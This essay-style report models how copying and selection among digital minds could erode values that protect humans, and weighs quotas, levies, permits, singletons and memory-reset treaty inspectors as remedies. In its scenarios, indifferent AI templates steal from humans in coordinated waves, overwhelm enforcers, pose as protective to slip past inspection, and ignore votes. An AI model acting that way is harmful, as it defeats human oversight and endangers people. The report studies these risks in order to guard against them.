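Shulman and Bostrom discuss several ways to defend special treatment for humans. Some theories base fair shares on bargaining power, which would weaken the human claim as humans lose power. Others allow communities to favour their own members, as states favour their citizens. But we might have closer ties to digital minds that work as our assistants or administrators than to distant human strangers. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppression, so digital minds might vote to end human privileges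 because they take equality seriously.

### When there are too few enforcers

Norms also need enforcement, which can collapse suddenly after a gradual decline. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) argue in *The dynamics of deterrence* that the same situation can settle into either a high or a low rate of violations. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman gives the example of a school class, where the same children with the same teacher may behave well or badly because of random accidents at the start of the lesson. Enforcers can deal with each person who breaks a rule if few people do, but if many do, most will get away with it.

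Suppose A's instances do all the enforcing, and investigating one theft from humans takes five of them one round. A theft raises a B instance's copying rate by 5 percentage points, and a conviction lowers it by 50. Stealing therefore raises the instance's expected copying rate if the chance of conviction is below 10%. If all of B's instances steal, the chance falls below 10% once A has less than a third of the population, after about 59 rounds. In a population of 1,000, A's 333 instances can then investigate about 67 thefts, a tenth of the 667 that B's instances commit.

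Theft then makes A decline faster. B's advantage rises from 5% towards 10% as convictions become rarer, and A falls from a third of the population to 1% in about 48 rounds instead of 80.

Theft might not start as soon as it could pay. If only 200 of the 1,000 instances come from A, those 200 can investigate 40 thefts a round, so they would catch a lone thief. Theft pays only if more than 400 of B's 800 instances steal in the same round. Humans would find this hard to coordinate, but instances of one template will tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they might all start stealing at once. Deterring them would then take more than 80 investigations a round, over twice as many as A's instances could manage.

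Kleiman argues that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect. In the example, outside help could stop the thefts, and A's 40 investigations might then be enough again. By the same reasoning, a brief failure of enforcement could do lasting damage.

Harsher penalties can partly make up for a shortage of enforcers. If a conviction lowered copying by 100 percentage points instead of 50, theft by all of B's instances would not be worthwhile until A fell below a fifth of the population, about 14 rounds later. A small increase in a penalty can also have a large effect. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025) reports simulations in which raising a fine just past a critical level increased one type of punisher from a negligible share to 80% of the population.

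Enforcers may also disappear faster than law-abiding minds. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) models a population in which some members contribute to a shared good and also pay to punish those who don't. Each time a few non-contributors appear, these punishers become less common relative to members who contribute but don't punish. Similarly, a template that respected human property but never investigated a theft would become more common relative to A. Operators would miss this change if they counted every law-abiding mind as protective.

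Norms can also change when all templates are copied equally. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites evidence that committed minorities can overturn conventions among language-model agents, although it cautions that such agents behave inconsistently in social simulations. Minds opposed to human privileges might therefore change how others behave long before becoming a majority, and a committed minority that protects humans might influence others in the opposite direction. Reversion would erase such influence from individual minds, but not from laws or written records.

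### Rights that depend less on shares

Property rights might protect humans even if they and their allies could not win a vote or a war. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive uses Alaska as an example. The other American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion, and would easily win if it resisted. Guive thinks they don't mainly because owners everywhere would fear being next, and the economy would collapse. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to respect human property, even after human labour had become obsolete.

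*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* in *If Anyone Builds It* objects that AI systems could respect each other's property and still take ours, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AI systems might also inspect each other's minds to verify honesty, or jointly design a successor they all trust. Humans lack the skills to take part safely in either arrangement.

Guive accepts that property rights might not protect humans if one AI dominated, if AI systems coordinated much better than humans, or if they could easily agree to recognise only AI owners. Guive thinks these cases are less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually and work alongside humans in mixed organisations. Property can be safe even when other owners are far more sophisticated, as it is for someone selling ice cream on a beach in an economy that includes Amazon.

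Unequal copying could lead to the cases that worry Guive. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI whose goals don't refer to itself produces a population with identical motives. If B had such goals, its instances would have little reason to fear theft by one another. Once B had replaced the other owners, hardly anyone would need property rights. Human property might therefore be safer among ten indifferent templates with competing aims than among copies of a single template.

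In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and Salib argue for giving AI systems contract and property rights so that they can trade with humans. Repeated small deals would give both sides a reason to keep the peace, because trade creates value over time and violence destroys it. They acknowledge that these rights are "not a panacea". Trade can protect a small minority, but only if that minority has something to sell. Guive notes that their proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour.

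Humans could also rely on treaties. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. Two parties that distrust each other could build one together if each could detect any flaws the other hid in it. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable party could inspect it, but the less capable party might be unable to design a good enough one. A treaty might also fail if one side grew much stronger. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to resources in space could quickly dwarf one without it, and could then coerce the smaller society with little loss to itself.

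Alliances might protect a minority too. Bostrom expects a conflict over resources to involve shifting alliances that include both eudaemonic agents and their rivals. If minds could prove they were permanently committed to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side and secure their future. He still considers this a costly and risky way to reach a stable peace.

Any of these arrangements would have to survive a lot of change within one human lifetime. Bostrom and Shulman worry that wars, revolutions and expropriations could happen at digital speed. Suppose a human society has one such upheaval per century, and digital society moves 100 times as fast. Someone who lived for 80 years would go through about 80 of them. Even if human property had a 99% chance of surviving each one, it would have only about a 45% chance of surviving them all.

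### How much help do humans need?

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao ask whether the amount of help that selection favours would be enough for humans to survive. They model human population growth per generation as:

g + E × (f × b − (1 − f) × d)

Here g is human growth without AI, f is the share of AI instances that help humans, b is the benefit from those instances, and d is the harm from the others. E measures human exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per human. When AI is rare, E is small, so humans can grow even if few instances help. Once AI is abundant, the same share of helpers may be too small for humans to keep growing.

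If E can't rise above some maximum, E_max, humans need the share of helpers to exceed:

(d − g ÷ E_max) ÷ (b + d)

If exposure has no limit, this becomes d ÷ (b + d). If the benefit from helpers is nine times the harm from other instances, humans then need more than 10% of instances to help.

Suppose, as in the earlier case, that shocks occur in 2% of cycles and helping lowers normal copying by 10%, but that AI lineages can also restore themselves at 5% of the human capacity. Selection favours some helping if humans are more than about 89% accurate in rewarding helpers, but it favours enough helping only if their accuracy exceeds about 96%. At 93% accuracy, it favours a population with about 6.3% helpers. If AI can outgrow humans without their support, the human population declines towards zero even though some instances continue to help.

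Lo and Zhao sampled illustrative combinations with required shares between 10% and 90%. Selection favoured some helping in 7.9% of cases, but enough to meet the required share in only 2.4%. Rewarding favoured instances with extra copies equal to 20% of normal copying raised the 2.4% to 36.4%.

Human numbers can in turn affect how AI behaves. If a larger human population can restore more AI instances after a shock, lineages gain more by helping humans. More help lets the human population grow further. If the human population shrinks, the same feedback can accelerate its decline.

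Lo and Zhao simulated this feedback 1,000 times from the same starting point, with a required share of 32% and different random shocks. In 52% of runs, the share of helpers that selection favoured exceeded 32% within ten human generations, after which the human population kept growing. In one of these runs, five shocks in the first generation slowed AI growth and gave humans time to expand. In another run, with only one shock, AI grew faster and the human population declined towards zero.

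Humans are safer if AI lineages can't restore themselves at all. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, the human population then can't shrink to nothing, even if selection favours too little helping. In one simulation, human decline left fewer people to restore AI systems, so shocks reduced the AI population and humans recovered.

Lo and Zhao assume, without deriving it from an economic model, that AI activity harms humans unless it helps them. This assumption could be true of indifferent minds that compete with humans for land and energy. But Bostrom gives the example of robots that own property and increase the total resources available to others. If the harm from indifferent minds is small enough that d is less than g ÷ E_max, the required share is below zero, so humans could survive without any protective minds.

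## Could rules on copying keep protective values in place?

Selection changes a population's values only if templates differ in their values and operators copy some more than others. Rules on copying could remove either condition, or leave both in place and limit what the most-copied templates gain. Most of the proposals come from Bostrom and Shulman, and we can test them on templates A and B.

### Fixed quotas

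A quota fixes how many instances of each template operators may run. If the quotas are 900 for A and 100 for B, both copying rates are 1 and the shares can't change, even though B works 5% faster. A regulator who wanted the population to grow could raise every quota by the same percentage.

The quota reduces output. If an instance of A produces 1 unit a day and an instance of B produces 1.05, the mixed population produces 1.005 units per machine, about 4.3% less than B alone would.

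Operators could evade the rule by registering more templates. B's operators might save an instance after one day's work, call it a new template and claim another 100 places. If they did this nine times, they would have 1,000 instances. To prevent this, the quota has to cover a whole lineage, and someone has to record which template each new one came from.

Selection could still occur within a lineage. Suppose one of the 900 places for A's lineage goes to a modified version that works 5% faster but no longer protects humans. If operators fill the places in proportion to output, this version will hold half of them after about 139 rounds. A regulator who only counted instances would miss the change, because A's lineage would still have its 900 places. To catch it, the regulator would have to test every new version before operators could use it.

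### Taxes and subsidies

Bostrom wants to stop competition from eliminating the eudaemonic agents described earlier. A ban on their rivals would be simple but wasteful, because the rivals do many jobs more efficiently. He prefers to tax the rivals and subsidise eudaemonic agents, so that the rivals do only the work that brings the greatest returns. He would restrain only minds that leave less room for eudaemonic agents, since many others are harmless or useful.

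In the example, a levy that takes a fraction τ of B's new copies lowers B's copying rate to 1.05 × (1 − τ). This equals A's rate of 1 when τ is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. The table shows the effects of other levies if A starts with 90% of the population.

| Levy on B's copies | B's copying rate after the levy | A's share after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 6% |
| 3% | 1.0185 | 59% |
| 4.8% | 1 | 90% |
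| 6% | 0.987 | 97% |

A levy of 4.8% keeps the shares where they are but doesn't restore them after a disturbance. If a new product doubled B's share to 20%, the share would stay there. A government could avoid this by raising the levy whenever A's share fell below a target and lowering it whenever the share rose above the target. The government would then not need to know the size of B's advantage.

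The levy can be smaller if the government gives the proceeds to A's operators to spend on copies. With A at 90% of the population, a levy of about 4.3% is enough, and both templates grow by 0.5% a round. With A at 10%, a levy of about 0.5% is enough, because nine instances of B support each instance of A. Subsidies could therefore preserve a small protective minority at little cost to each taxpayer.

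Any such tax needs inspectors who can tell the two kinds apart. If they misjudge 10% of each kind, they will tax some of A and miss some of B, and the tax needed to restore the balance without a subsidy rises to about 5.9%. Raising the tax further doesn't help if B can pass as protective with little loss of copying. If pretending lowers B's copying by 2%, B will grow by 2.9% a round at any tax rate.

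According to the formulas in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, no penalty on copying will favour genuine helpers if evaluators misjudge too many instances. In the case discussed earlier, where helping lowers copying by 10% and pretending to help lowers it by 15%, the limit is about 27% of instances. Governments may therefore gain more from better inspection than from higher taxes.

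### Permits, bonds and shared votes

Shulman and Bostrom suggest several limits on minds that can copy themselves at will. A government might issue a fixed number of permits to reproduce, or require anyone who makes a copy to post a bond large enough to meet the copy's needs. It might also make the creator share their vote with the copy.

Permits work like quotas if each one is tied to a particular lineage. If owners can sell them to any lineage, B's operators will usually outbid A's, because an instance of B earns $105 a day on a machine where an instance of A earns $100. Tradable permits would therefore limit the total number of minds but not each lineage's share of them.

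A bond makes every copy more expensive. If operators spend all their earnings on copies, the bond lowers A's and B's copying rates in the same proportion. But it removes one source of selection, the advantage that a basic income gives to minds eager to copy themselves, because such a mind could no longer make a copy and leave taxpayers to support it.

Making copies share their original's vote doesn't slow B's growth, but it prevents that growth from changing the law. In the version of the example with a growing population, B has 88,168 instances after 139 rounds, and A has 900. With shared votes, B's instances hold only 100 votes in total, and A's still hold 900. If the hardware is full, only about ten instances of A remain by then. If votes stay within a lineage, each of those ten has about 90 votes, which would make them obvious targets for bribery or manipulation.

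A state would need a further rule to deter illegal copying. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they have the same moral status as other minds. None of these voting rules would help humans if B's instances ran the army and ignored the outcome of the vote.

### One approved template

A government could remove variation by approving a single protective template and banning the rest. It would then not need to measure copying rates, but every instance would share any flaw in the template.

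Suppose testing leaves a 1% chance that a template will abandon humans in a crisis. If the government approves only one template, there is a 1% chance that every digital mind will do so. If it approves ten templates in equal numbers, and their flaws are independent, there is about a 9.6% chance that at least one is flawed. But the chance that six or more are flawed, enough to make up a majority of digital minds, is about two in ten billion.

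The templates' flaws would probably not be independent, because templates that passed the same test could share the flaws it missed. Using different tests and developers would help reduce this overlap. With several templates, the government would also need quotas or taxes to keep the flawed ones from spreading.

### Keeping count of the copies

All these rules depend on controlling who makes copies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want that control to be central and complete, according to the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They defend early action with the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to environmental damage. In their reply to Boudry, they quote the declaration's rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle supports acting early,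 but it covers only cost-effective measures, so people can still disagree about how complete the control should be.

*Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of robots that reproduce, describes how their reproduction might be controlled centrally. Robots would be built only in one or a few reproduction centres, where staff would count them, limit daily production and test new ones before release. Staff could also stop reproduction entirely with a "kill switch".

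Digital minds would be harder to confine, because copying one takes only a file and a suitable computer. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any computer that could run such minds, including privately owned ones. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that sees everything on a machine, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories.

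Rana and Singh propose more specific controls for present-day AI agents. Developers would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and changes to models. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. Agents could not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to show that they could shut their agents down. The lineage records would help a regulator enforce quotas on lineages.

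These thresholds are better suited to detecting runaway replication than a gradual loss of protective values. A firm could approve every copy by hand, keep perfect records and pass all the shutdown tests, yet still order 5% more copies of B each round. To detect this, a regulator would also need to know how many instances of each template were running and how protective each template was. The regulator could then use the Price equation to work out whether the firm's choices were lowering the population's average protectiveness.

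### Why one country's rules may not be enough

Bostrom argues that a local power can control selection within its borders only until selection begins to act on the powers themselves. Like Shulman, he expects countries that maximise production to outgrow those that restrain it. Countries that restrain production might abandon their policies early if they foresee being outgrown.

Suppose one country taxes B and subsidises A to keep 90% of its population protective, so its total population grows by 0.5% a round. A neighbour that starts at the same size runs only B and grows by 5% a round. After about 53 rounds, or less than eight weeks with daily restarts, the neighbour is ten times as large. Protective minds still make up 90% of the first country but only about 8% of the two countries combined.

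The argument is much weaker if protecting humans slows a country's growth very little. If it lowered growth by 0.01% a round, the country's neighbour would take about 23,000 rounds to become ten times as large. That is 63 years at one round a day, long enough to negotiate. Growth also requires energy and materials, so a country that had filled its territory with hardware could expand further only by trade, conquest or settling space.

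Bostrom's solution is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Because it would have no outside competitors, it could give up some production without another power overtaking it. It would also have to prevent internal changes from overturning its constitution, perhaps through separate tax codes for different kinds of mind and a ban on creating the most dangerous ones.

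Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a stable alliance of leading powers. A widely shared moral code might also qualify if it included a way to enforce itself. A singleton could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, since it could intervene later if one became dangerous. It could keep distant colonies under its laws by sending out only settlers that wanted to obey them and to pass that wish on to their descendants. It could also delay settling space until it knew how to make such settlers reliable.

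Bostrom's argument for a singleton is conditional on competition leading to a bad future by default. He doesn't claim that the world needs one now, and he treats the choice of present policies as a separate question. To preserve protective templates, major powers would have to limit copying together, because if a rule bound only some of them, the others would gain by growing.

### Inspectors who forget

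Rival powers will limit copying only if they can check that others are doing the same. Each would have to let foreign inspectors examine its computers, where they might also learn its military secrets. Shulman suggests using reversion to solve this problem. He imagines states whose governments consist of copies from different lineages:

1. Each party supplies copies of its own lineage to a joint inspection team.
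2. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering and lets all of them see the same evidence.
3. The team tests citizens and looks for breaches of the treaty.
4. Each member has an independent way to alert the world, but messages must be short and public so that nobody can hide a code in them.
5. The program regularly returns the inspectors to their saved states, so they forget what they saw.

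The parties can therefore admit inspectors without giving an enemy the information it needs to attack. Shulman thinks such teams could, on a larger scale, unite many groups of emulations into a singleton.

Inspectors are themselves copies of chosen templates, which limits how much a larger team helps. Suppose an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing a hidden data centre. Ten inspectors who judge independently would all miss it about once in 1,000 inspections. Ten copies of one template that see the same evidence might all miss it half the time. Inspectors from different lineages provide more protection, unless they have all learned the same methods.

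Forgetting also makes slow violations harder to notice. If a state moved 1% of its registered hardware to a secret site each month, about 21% would be missing after two years, but no single inspection would show a large change. Public reports would need enough figures for later inspectors to compare.

Selection could act on the inspectors too. If governments renewed the inspector templates that caused the fewest diplomatic disputes, lenient inspectors would gradually replace strict ones. A treaty could prevent this by requiring that every party approve each replacement and that candidates be tested on staged violations. But old templates will eventually fail to understand new technology, so the parties can't put off choosing replacements indefinitely.

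A more basic problem with Shulman's proposal is that the treaty may come too late. He assumes that competing groups of self-sacrificing emulations already run the major states, and he warns that selection might give these emulations inhuman values before they reach an agreement. He therefore suggests shaping early emulations by carefully selecting and testing them. Humans would need to secure good templates before the treaty, because it would preserve the values of whoever signed it.

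### How stable could an enforcer be?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine how long an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue one set of goals. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they think it could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

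They argue that the usual causes of political change would have less effect on a world institution. It would face no foreign states, whose armies have ended many regimes. AI systems need not age and die as human leaders do. This difference may matter less than it seems, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they didn't age. AI systems that shared the institution's goals would also not join a revolt, the way soldiers and officials sometimes do.

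The institution could also remove random changes by taking majority votes among systems with slightly different experiences. Testing would still have gaps, because a mind might behave badly only in response to something that it can recognise but testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The institution could look for such intentions directly in the mind's workings, or supervise the mind more closely whenever something unprecedented happened.

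Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storing information and defending against rivals solid. They are less certain that an institution could keep its AI systems' motivations stable, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. Their main uncertainty about outside attacks is cybersecurity, since centralised power might be easier to disable with a single breach.

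If the paper is right, humans might not need a protective majority, because a protective minority could enforce the rules as long as it controlled enough hardware and weapons. But keeping that control also depends on limiting copying. If instances of A ran on 99% of the world's hardware and private firms used the other 1% for B, a 5% advantage per round for B would bring the two level after about 94 rounds. A dominant institution would therefore have to limit private copying from the start. The paper explains how such an institution could survive, but covers in much less detail how competing states would agree to create one.

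Stability would also help a tyrant. Human police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but digital police who are reset to a template would refuse only if the template would have refused, and a tyrant would have tested for that. Bostrom accepts that a singleton increases the risk of permanent global oppression. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to supervise autonomous security forces jointly, which would make it harder for one group to seize power. Joint supervision offers less protection to people outside those groups. If the founders of a treaty agreed to oppress everyone else, inspectors from their own lineages might enforce that agreement perfectly.

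### Reproductive liberty

Limits on having children seem to violate a basic liberty. Shulman and Bostrom respond by asking whether we would accept the same limits for humans who could reproduce as easily as digital minds. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and produce a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict its use, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system. Bostrom and Shulman also compare limits on copying to campaign finance laws, which restrict the political speech of billionaires and corporations because of their unusual power.

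These comparisons support limiting how fast minds multiply more than they support favouring minds with particular values. Taxing B because it doesn't care about humans resembles taxing people for their beliefs. A rule allowing every instance exactly one replacement would stop selection while treating A and B alike. It would also preserve whatever mix of minds existed when it began, so it would help humans only if governments adopted it while protective minds were still common.

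Enforcers would have to decide what to do with an unlicensed copy. Deleting it would end a life because of something its creator did, but letting it run would reward the creator. Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing the saved states of early AI systems so that society can compensate those systems once it is safe, and this might also apply to unlicensed copies. Storage avoids permanent destruction, though a copy might still object to being stopped for decades.

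Resetting inspectors would add many more short lives. A team of ten at each of 1,000 data centres, reset daily, would require 3.65 million fresh copies a year. Anyone who thinks that ending an instance is a serious harm would have to weigh that harm against the wars or oppression that inspection might prevent.

### Consent and moral error

Designers could create minds that willingly accept limits on their copying. The earlier objection to fixing a mind's convictions applies particularly to voting. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel for this objection. If a government creates most of the voters and designs them to support its rules, their approval is poor evidence that the rules are fair.

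Bostrom and Shulman add that if a mind will probably suffer, its approval of its own creation doesn't make creating it acceptable. A template's consent to short runs or strict quotas therefore doesn't show that its instances have good lives.

Even well-meant rules could preserve today's moral errors. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* compares an AGI-enforced constitution to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the US Constitution. The ghosts' views would be final, and the arrangement could last indefinitely. Madison held people in slavery, so a constitution that deferred to him might have prevented later generations from abolishing it.

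Temporary rules would reduce this danger, but selection could resume when they expired, just as good behaviour can fade after human control ends. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making an institution resistant to all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that remove the desire to reverse them.

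For templates, this could mean fixing quotas for a limited period and requiring a broad vote of humans and digital minds to renew or change them. Copies of the same template would have to share votes, or the most-copied template could decide the outcome. The government could also keep the files of templates it no longer allowed anyone to run, so that later generations could start them again if they concluded that it had excluded the wrong minds.
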